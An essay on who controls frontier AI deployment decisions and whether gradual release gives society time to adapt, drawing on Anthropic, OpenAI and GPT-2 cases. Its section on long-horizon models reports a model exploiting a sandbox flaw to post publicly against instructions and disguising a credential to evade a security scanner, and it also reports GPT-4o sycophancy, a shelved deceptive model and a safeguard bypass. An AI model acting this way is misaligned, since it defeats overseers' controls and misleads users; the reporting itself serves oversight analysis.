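# Democratic control of frontier AI decisions and the case for gradual deployment

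## Who makes frontier AI decisions and what gradual release is

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models. These frontier developers also decide whether to use a new model internally, who outside the company may use it, and on what terms. Their choices affect people who never buy the product. For example, if a new model can find a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital has a stake in who gets that model first.

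Two common proposals for handling this are gradual release and democratic control. Under gradual release, developers introduce more capable systems in steps, so that laws, defences and habits can adjust between steps. Under democratic control, the public, directly or through accountable representatives, makes some of these decisions or can overrule the people who do. A company can practise gradual release without democratic control, and that is mostly the current arrangement.

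### Seven decisions about one model

At a US-based developer, the main decisions in a model's life are divided roughly as follows. Company boards, and in some places statutes, set outer limits on all of them.

| Decision | Who makes it today | Who outside the company can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train the model, and whether to keep training | The developer | No outsider holds a routine veto |
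| Whether to use it internally | The developer | No outsider holds a routine veto |
| Who gets early access | The developer, in 2026 sometimes with government approval | The US government |
| When to release it | The developer | The US government, by order or by pressure |
| How it should behave | The developer | Nobody directly; governments and customers can press for changes |
| Which uses to forbid | The developer | Nobody directly; a large customer can retaliate |
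| When to withdraw it | The developer, or the US government by order | The developer can contest an order |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos line of models is a useful case because Anthropic published an account of the early decisions and the US government intervened in the later ones.

Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to train the first model in the line, Claude Mythos Preview. It worked under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and dangers, states that risk assessments under this policy also inform whether and how to continue a training run, so Anthropic can reconsider the decision to train during the run. Outside pressure can discourage caution. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) recounts that in the weeks before the leaders of frontier developers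 met at the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump threatened the developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down.

The next step was internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model, including one that the public cannot use. (External deployment is use by anyone else.) Internal deployment carries risks because the model works on the company's code and infrastructure. After early signs of unusual capability, Anthropic first held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card came out. Anthropic later disclosed that early internal versions had taken some problematic actions, and that it had discovered oversights late in its own evaluations. A day is a short time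 to find such problems, and Anthropic conducted the review itself. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on how a new model changes Anthropic's published risk assessment, also works for Anthropic.

The company then had to choose who would get the model early. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic therefore kept it off general sale and offered it only for cybersecurity work, to organisations that maintain important software, about 150 of them according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Those organisations could repair their flaws while other firms had to wait for the tool. Anthropic stated that its own scaling policy had not required the restriction. The company chose to be cautious,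 and different managers could have chosen otherwise under the same policy.

General release followed on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after the system card. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone in under three months from judging that no existing safeguards sufficed to selling a public version. That version, Claude Fable 5, shared an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. US and British government testers and private organisations had helped to probe Fable's safeguards beforehand, but Anthropic still decided whether to launch it. The government did have informal influence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic's AI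 models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), it also asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily, which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

The developer also decides how the model should behave. Anthropic describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude in a document it calls a constitution, and trains the model towards it. A separate usage policy lists what customers may not do. The limits in that policy led to a dispute with the Department of Defense. Bove reports that the department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A question about surveillance and weapons thus depended on a company's terms and a department's power as a buyer.

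In the case of withdrawal, an outsider plainly overruled the company. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after launch, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws. The government restored access to Mythos for more than 100 US companies and agencies on 26 June, and general access to Fable returned on 1 July.

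Most of the detail here comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to present the risk as small. Still, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, and complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Austin goes further and describes AI governance in 2026 as a whole as executives and officials deciding in private without political accountability. That is a little too strong for the June order, since an elected administration issued it, though voters had no published reasoning by which to judge it.

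Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, set a stricter test, defining control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse course in time, with something to lose if they fail to act. They argue that different people now hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them, and that at most laboratories outsiders can only ask, warn or publish. The Fable order imposed a stop without a standing procedure for checking. The measures that followed were mostly voluntary. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began to set up their own standards body, which, as Austin notes, has no public regulator above it.

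### Releasing in steps

Iterative deployment means releasing successively more capable systems and learning from their use, instead of holding back until one large release. Staged release is narrower and means releasing one model in steps, by size, feature or group of users. Anthropic has done both with its Mythos line. It staged access by giving Mythos-level capability first to partners, then to the public with stronger safeguards, and it has since released successors. The current one, *Claude Fable 5.2*, is available to anyone with a paid plan.

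Staged release was originally a precaution against misuse. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a developer that pauses between stages to see how people use the system and to weigh the risks and benefits of the next version. According to the paper, the pauses may also give societies time and notice to strengthen vulnerable systems and institutions. This second benefit is societal adaptation, meaning changes in law, institutions, defences and habits that reduce the harm or increase the benefit of a given AI capability. OpenAI has based much of its public case for iterative deployment on societal adaptation.

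Releasing a model in steps is only useful if the developer can stop at a step or go back, and that depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can add a filter, close an account or, as on 12 June, shut the model off entirely. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and then run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. The developer can delete its own copy or publish a safer version, but the downloaded copies keep working, so an open-weight model can't be recalled as Fable was.

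Many arrangements lie between fully closed and fully open release, and some turn out to be more open than the developer intended. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers case by case, to prevent misuse. Seger and colleagues note that within about a week someone had leaked the weights onto a public file-sharing network. Meta could not undo that release. Google researchers withheld the code for a method of cloning artistic styles, but one person reproduced the method in 11 days and published it, without taking anything from Google. A staged release therefore lasts only until someone leaks or reproduces what the developer is withholding, whatever date the developer has planned for the next stage.

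### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies often describe wide release as democratisation. Seger and colleagues separate four things that people mean by the word:

- Democratising use makes AI systems available to more people, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or free access.
- Democratising development lets more people help to design and build them. More than 1,000 volunteers, for example, worked on BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages.
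- Democratising profits spreads the wealth that AI generates, by taxation, say, or by a binding pledge from firms to give away part of any profits above some very high threshold.
- Democratising governance spreads influence over the decisions themselves, including decisions about who may use, build and profit.

Wider access to AI and shared governance of it can conflict. An AI tool for drug discovery benefits a fairly small group of researchers, and someone could use it to find new toxins. If an informed public wanted access restricted, shared governance would mean that fewer people could use the tool. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider access has value only where it matches the interests and values of the people it affects. Someone who regards access to powerful tools as an individual right that a majority may not vote away will reject that ordering,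 but must still accept that having a tool is different from having a say over it.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those users could adopt it, complain about it or switch to a competitor, but they had no vote on its terms. Anthropic set the classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests for dangerous content, to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. It expected this to frustrate people and accepted that in order to offer the model's other abilities widely. It also began keeping customer data for 30 days. After the June order, Anthropic worked with the government on another classifier, which blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged more innocent coding requests. All of these choices may have been sensible. A user who thought the safeguards too strict or too loose could leave, but that would not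 decide what Anthropic built. People who never used Fable but depended on software it might help to attack did not even have the option of leaving.

### Consultation and control

A company can give the public a weaker or stronger say in its decisions. In a public consultation, it collects views but still makes the decision itself. The public begins to have control when the company can no longer ignore the public's answer.

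*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) divides this difference into six levels. Suppose a developer needs rules on how far its model may go in persuading people. At level 0 the developer writes them. At level 1 a representative panel of the public makes recommendations, which the developer interprets as it likes. At level 2 the panel drafts the rules, which take effect unless the developer vetoes or amends them through a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 the panel's rules bind the developer if they are feasible. At level 4 the developer no longer chooses when to ask the public, because it has committed in advance to a binding process whenever some condition is met, such as the planned deployment of a new model. At level 5 public bodies also decide when and how such processes run.

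Level 1 is consultation and level 3 is control. Level 2 could be either, depending on how hard the veto is to use. A company can also use different levels for different decisions. For example, the public's decision on release might be open to veto while its decision on the model's rules of conduct is binding. Ovadya and colleagues do not treat a higher level as always better, since binding a company to the decision of an uninformed or unrepresentative panel could do harm.

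Public involvement so far is near the bottom of the scale. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project of 2023, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. Anthropic trained a research model on the result. It then chose which of the public's principles to keep, and later used one in training a model that it deployed.

Partners had access to Mythos nine weeks before the public did. Whether that was long enough depends on what the maintainers of the world's software repaired in that time, and more generally on whether gradual release gives society time it can use. If nine weeks had been too short, someone would have needed the authority to delay the public release further. In June 2026, that authority lay with Anthropic's management or the US executive branch, and the other question is who should hold it.

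## The argument that gradual release gives society time to adapt

OpenAI has argued since at least 2023 that people, companies and governments adjust to AI better when it reaches them in steps. The argument is plausible, but it depends on several claims, some with much better evidence than others.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one. If OpenAI deployed successively more powerful systems, it argued, people could experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, the economy could adapt, and governments could put regulation in place. People could also work out together what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been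 wrong so far, which made it hard to plan without trying things out.

OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if releases did too much to empower malicious actors, disrupt society or accelerate an unsafe race. It also acknowledged that developers might have to slow down to give society enough time to adapt, even if no technical problem required it. It called for public standards on when to stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one, but gave no measure of its own for deciding when releases were doing too much harm.

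OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, ties the argument to a view of how AI develops. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, which developers could prepare for only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to deserve. It now expected a series of systems, each more useful than the last, with developers making the next system safe by learning from the current one. On this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety", which is a stronger claim than the one in 2023. OpenAI still said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users, or release tools that the model had developed instead of the model itself.

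Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the case in *Our principles* in April 2026. He wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, understand it and integrate it, "and that requires time" (Altman, 2026). He said that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and he expected periods in which developers would have to work with governments to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further. He also wanted democratic processes, and not just AI labs, to decide key questions about AI. In 2023 OpenAI expected gradual release to give society time, but Altman's statement that society needs time leaves open whether gradual release provides it.

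By the end of November, OpenAI was also discussing a limit on AI capability. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) becomes relative to people. This limit is a different safeguard from gradual release, because a developer can pass any level of capability in small steps.

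### Five premises

For gradual release to give society useful time, five things have to be true:

1. Capability grows in small steps.
2. Release shows people what is coming.
3. Lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones.
4. Developers can reverse their mistakes.
5. Institutions can respond before the next step.

Doing one part of adapting well doesn't make up for doing another badly. For example, if a legislature needs two years to pass a law and a much stronger model arrives every six months, clearly foreseeing each model will hardly help legislators keep up.

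### Small steps and sudden effects

OpenAI's case for small steps rests partly on its account of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that it first withheld and then released in stages. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed that caution to its old belief that AGI would arrive in a single jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about GPT-2, disputed this account, as reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that the release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that none of the caution came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He worried that a company that remembers GPT-2 as an overreaction will put the burden of proof on people who raise concerns about later models, and will "just keep shipping" unless they have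 overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

In his 2026 account, Altman partly concedes this by crediting the GPT-2 episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, though he still calls the original worry "misplaced" in retrospect. That fairly describes how things turned out, but it doesn't show that waiting was a bad decision, since nobody knew in 2019 what people would do with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Critics at the time wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, but releasing in steps lets a developer test whether a fear is justified while it can still switch the model off.

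Mowshowitz also doubts that the steps are small. He thinks important changes can happen between one model and the next, so that existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat, though he doesn't expect AI to go overnight from nearly useless to improving itself. He lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among plausible past examples of such changes. He also points out that when a trend is exponential, people who wait for visible effects will respond too late.

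A model's effects can change suddenly even when its abilities improve steadily. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps in a row and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. At 80% per step, the model completes about 11% of attacks. At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. A developer that tracks the success rate per step would report moderate progress, while a hospital's security staff would find that most attacks now succeed, when most used to fail.

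Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He said some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones, and he was not convinced that the difference in impact between successive systems would be small. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI said that even if the transition to AGI started slowly, it expected the transition "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". The assumption that each release changes little is therefore weakest when the systems are most powerful.

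None of this makes gradual release a bad policy today. Mowshowitz supports it at current levels of capability, subject to proper precautions, and says it can be great if developers use it partly to figure out when to stop. OpenAI also says it might stop or restrict releases. The disagreement is about how much evidence of danger a developer should need before doing so.

### Seeing what is coming

People can only prepare for a capability if they notice it, and they can use a publicly released product without learning what it can do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can converse like a person, while daily life went on much as before. Most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and OpenAI called the gap between how most people used AI and what it could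 do "immense". Developers also use some models internally before anyone outside can try them, so even people who follow AI closely learn about the newest capabilities late.

Release is better than laboratory testing at showing how people behave. For example, a laboratory test can't show that users will start asking a chatbot whether to leave their spouse, because they have to have the chatbot first.

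*Artificial Canaries*, a chapter on anticipatory and democratic governance of AI, proposes another way to get notice, which is to look for early warning signs of transformative applications. These are developments which show that an application is close enough to influence but has not yet had its effects. Such signs could give policymakers time without first exposing the public to the application. But experts disagree substantially about when to expect particular advances, so officials might prepare for the wrong one, whereas with a released model they can at least examine something that exists.

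### Learning from use

OpenAI has published accounts of two failures that it found only after people had started using a model. Both are good evidence that a developer can learn from use, but much weaker evidence that the public can adapt.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

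OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to favour answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

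Before launch, the update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

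The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI learned from this. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. It also discovered how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. But experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix and affected the whole industry.

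The case also shows a limit of releasing in stages. OpenAI tried the update on a small group first, and the result encouraged it to go ahead. But the trial measured whether people liked the model, and the problem was that they liked it for bad reasons. Users also had little chance to adapt, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Someone who asked for advice on Wednesday and again on Saturday had no particular reason to suspect that a different version was answering.

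The second failure happened inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When OpenAI gave the model to staff for limited, monitored use, it behaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured.

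In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted the result.

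In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner detected an access credential and stopped it, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it did this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

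This strongly supports starting with a few users, watching them closely and keeping the ability to stop. But only OpenAI was learning. Its staff found the failures, chose the remedies and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The public read about it only after use had resumed, so a regulator or a hospital could not have prepared before then.

Both cases also bear on whether lessons from one model apply to the next. In 2025 OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. This proved true with the long-running model, because tests designed for shorter tasks had missed its worst behaviour. The general method carried over better than the specific tests. Mowshowitz expects a harder case, in which a more capable model defeats existing safety methods and makes each failure more dangerous. These problems are likely to arise together because greater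 capability causes both. A long record of successful repairs would then be weak evidence about the next model. OpenAI replies that better models can also help with safety work, for example by writing critiques that help people notice flaws, but it acknowledges that nobody has yet proven this approach for superintelligence.

### Reversing a mistake

Switching a model off doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the speedrun post on GitHub but notes that several contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited the post, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. The leaked information was a harmless trick for training small models, but if it had been a way to break into widely used software, closing the post would also have come too late.

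Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. OpenAI's approach of starting with limited access addresses this concern for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad personal advice, but works poorly for harms that a single user or leak could cause.

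Mistakes also become harder to reverse as people come to depend on a technology. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recounts his argument that people can control a technology early on but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

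Gradual release seems to address the dilemma directly because it reveals some of the effects while change is still easy. Shen (2026), however, lists rapid iterative development among the features of AI that make the dilemma worse. Both can be right, because each release teaches the developer something but also gives more people a reason to object if the product is withdrawn. For example, OpenAI did not learn that people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice until many already did.

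Collingridge favoured small steps, but he set demanding conditions for them. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct, and to avoid decisions they could not make incrementally. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

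An update to ChatGPT does well by these standards because OpenAI can undo it in a day or so, but the business behind it does badly. Altman says OpenAI is buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, and is pushing to build data centres around the world. A company with those commitments can easily withdraw one version of a model, but it would find it much harder to stop selling more capable models.

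Collingridge also thought that learning by trial and error required interest groups to share power, with each group holding a veto. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not explaining who should count as affected or how those people would gain influence. Even so, his version of incremental change would require more than OpenAI's, which adopts the small steps but gives the people affected by them no veto.

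### Release and competition

A release can also speed up the next one. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" that massively increased the use of AI, interest in it and spending on it. ChatGPT brought OpenAI money and attention and helped turn it into a product company. Rivals can also learn from a released model, and if every developer gets used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, each will find it harder to wait. All of this could happen even if capability grew smoothly.

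In 2023, OpenAI listed an unsafe race among the possible downsides of deployment. In its November 2026 statement, it also argues that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. A more specific reply to the concern about a race is that if several developers are about to reach the same capability, one that holds back delays the capability very little and leaves the public less informed.

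That reply is stronger for the tenth model with a given ability than for the first, because rivals learn from the first release that the ability is possible and that customers will pay for it. ChatGPT's release gave the public early notice of what was coming and probably also made it come sooner. It's hard to say which effect was larger, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't released it.

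### The speed of institutions

The remaining premise is that institutions can respond in time. The most reassuring view of it comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay puts AI in the same broad class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. It distinguishes invention (developing new AI methods), innovation (turning them into products), adoption (deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the product's spread through the economy). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage limits how fast change can happen, so they expect transformative effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

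*AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Some readers took "normal" to mean that AI would bring few surprises. A later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, clarifies that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee.

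The current version of the view gives more weight to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also say that institutions need serious reforms, and that slowing change can provide valuable time as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become a goal in itself.

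If they are right, OpenAI's argument becomes easier to defend. Even a large jump in capability would reach most workplaces slowly, and lawmakers could watch the early adopters before the rest followed. Slow adoption helps most with effects that depend on organisations changing how they work, such as job losses. It helps much less with attacks, and it also delays protection against them. A criminal can use a better hacking tool without retraining a department or waiting for a purchasing committee, but the hospital under attack may have to do both before it can improve its defences.

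In its 2025 recommendations, OpenAI acknowledged that society's chance to adapt depends on how fast AI advances. If AI is a normal technology, it wrote, society will have that chance and conventional policy should work. If superintelligence instead develops and spreads faster than anything before it, OpenAI expected ordinary regulation to achieve little, and it proposed working closely with the executive branches of several governments. This concession is significant because society would most need time to adapt in a rapid transition.

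Events in autumn 2026 gave some idea of what a faster pace looks like. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, describes a wave of disclosures, which some people called "Black October", that frontier AI systems had found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. Dean Ball, who is head of strategic futures at OpenAI but was giving his own views, expects another capability to require its own urgent project soon and these projects to overlap. In OpenAI's argument, institutions deal with one step before the next arrives, whereas in Ball's account they are still dealing with several at once.

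### Counting the months

The question of whether institutions can keep up comes down to two lengths of time. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Response time is how long an institution needs to notice the capability, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. Subtracting one from the other gives the margin:

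margin = adaptation buffer − response time

A negative margin means the capability becomes widely available before the institution is ready for it. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real model.

Suppose a new capability will become widely available 12 months after it first appears, but the responsible institution needs 18 months to respond. Its response will come six months too late. If the developer limits access for eight more months, the capability will become widely available in month 20, two months after the institution is ready.

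Suppose the developer divides the same advance into four smaller releases, in months 3, 6, 9 and 12, instead of extending the period of limited access. The full capability still becomes widely available in month 12, and the institution still needs until month 18, so society is six months late. Splitting an advance into more releases makes each step smaller but doesn't by itself give society more time.

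The smaller releases can help indirectly if the early ones lead the institution to act sooner. Suppose the release in month 3 shortens the time spent noticing and debating the problem by four months. The response time then falls to 14 months, and society is only two months late.

| Illustrative case | Buffer (months) | Response time (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release in month 12 | 12 | 18 | 6 months late |
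| Eight more months of limited access | 20 | 18 | 2 months early |
| Four smaller releases, the last in month 12 | 12 | 18 | 6 months late |
| Four smaller releases that speed up the response | 12 | 14 | 2 months late |
| Eight more months of limited access, but a rival releases the capability in month 15 | 15 | 18 | 3 months late |

More releases can also create more work. If a regulator needs six months to write a rule for each version, can write only one rule at a time, and faces a new version every three months, it falls another three months behind with every release.

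Institutions adapt at different speeds, but the calculation treats society as a single institution. A software company might repair a flaw in weeks while a legislature takes years to change liability law, so a delay that is ample for the company can be far too short for the legislature. Limited access also makes people who would use the capability well wait along with those who would misuse it.

Who can use the time also matters. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, but the outside organisations that had to repair their software had it for at most about nine of those weeks. During the first six, almost nobody outside Anthropic could begin to respond.

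## Setting the pace of release

A developer that wants to give society more time can delay the public's access to a model, its own use of the model, or the training of the next one. Slowing one of these doesn't necessarily slow the others. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes a pause, which stops AI development for a while, from pacing, which means choosing its speed and going slower when faster progress would overwhelm institutions. He also complains that nobody knows yet what pacing would mean in practice.

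Developers have tried or proposed four main methods:

| Method | What it delays | What can carry on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing smaller versions first | Public access to the largest version | Internal use, training of the successor, copying by others |
| Selected users first | General access | Internal use, and use by the chosen organisations |
| Conditions for release | Release of any model that fails them | Internal use and further training, unless the conditions cover those too |
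| A waiting period before AI research | The model's help in building its successor | Research by people and older models, other internal uses, public release |

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI combined the first two methods when it released GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), it announced that it had trained a version with 1.5 billion parameters but would release only a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the larger model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

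| Date in 2019 | Largest version the public could download | Who had larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI and partners in AI and security research |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI and four research organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model was now public |

(OpenAI's early posts give 117 million and 345 million for the two smallest versions, because OpenAI had miscounted.)

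It made sense to divide the release by size because the smaller versions wrote less coherently. OpenAI couldn't take back any version once it had published the weights, so it was sensible to start with the one that would do the least harm if the decision proved wrong. In May, OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already train a similar one.

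The staged release of GPT-2 produced some useful measurements. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. They also had people score the credibility of text from different sizes of the model, and OpenAI reported averages of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The last step added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to take it. The Cornell team could measure that step before the public release only because OpenAI had shared the full model with it privately.

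OpenAI also learned that people couldn't rely on software to spot machine-written text. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but if such text is rare, most of the articles a detector like that flags can still be human-written. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of the flagged articles will be human-written. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

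By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that someone could adapt GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its finding also covered only weaker versions of the model, because the public had not yet used the full one.

Staged release delayed public access to the full model by about nine months but slowed the field much less. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers released larger models than GPT-2 before OpenAI finished its schedule. OpenAI completed it anyway, partly to give later developers an example of the whole process. The delay lasted that long because others also held back. Hugging Face, a company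 that hosts and develops AI models, had decided not to release the full-sized model. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model and had also decided not to release it.

### Selected users first

Early access works best when the people who get it can use it to help everyone else, as when Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos to repair widely used software. The four research organisations that partnered with OpenAI on GPT-2 instead studied disinformation, extremist use, bias and the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings could change its plan to release the full model.

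Early access is only a marketing schedule unless its results can delay the next stage. Even when they can, the developer still chooses the partners, and it may prefer customers who are keen on the product to critics who would look hard for faults. Early access also gives the chosen organisations an advantage over their competitors, which grows the longer the delay lasts. A fixed end date limits this unfairness, but it means that release goes ahead whether or not the partners have finished their work.

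### Conditions for release

A developer can instead make release depend on a result, such as passing a set of safety tests. This has an advantage over setting a date, because a bad result stops the release for as long as the problem lasts. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, as the foundation for how it defines and manages the most serious dangers of advanced AI.

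OpenAI applied its own conditions in September 2026, when it dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

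Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the release. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight because OpenAI alone had decided that the model failed.

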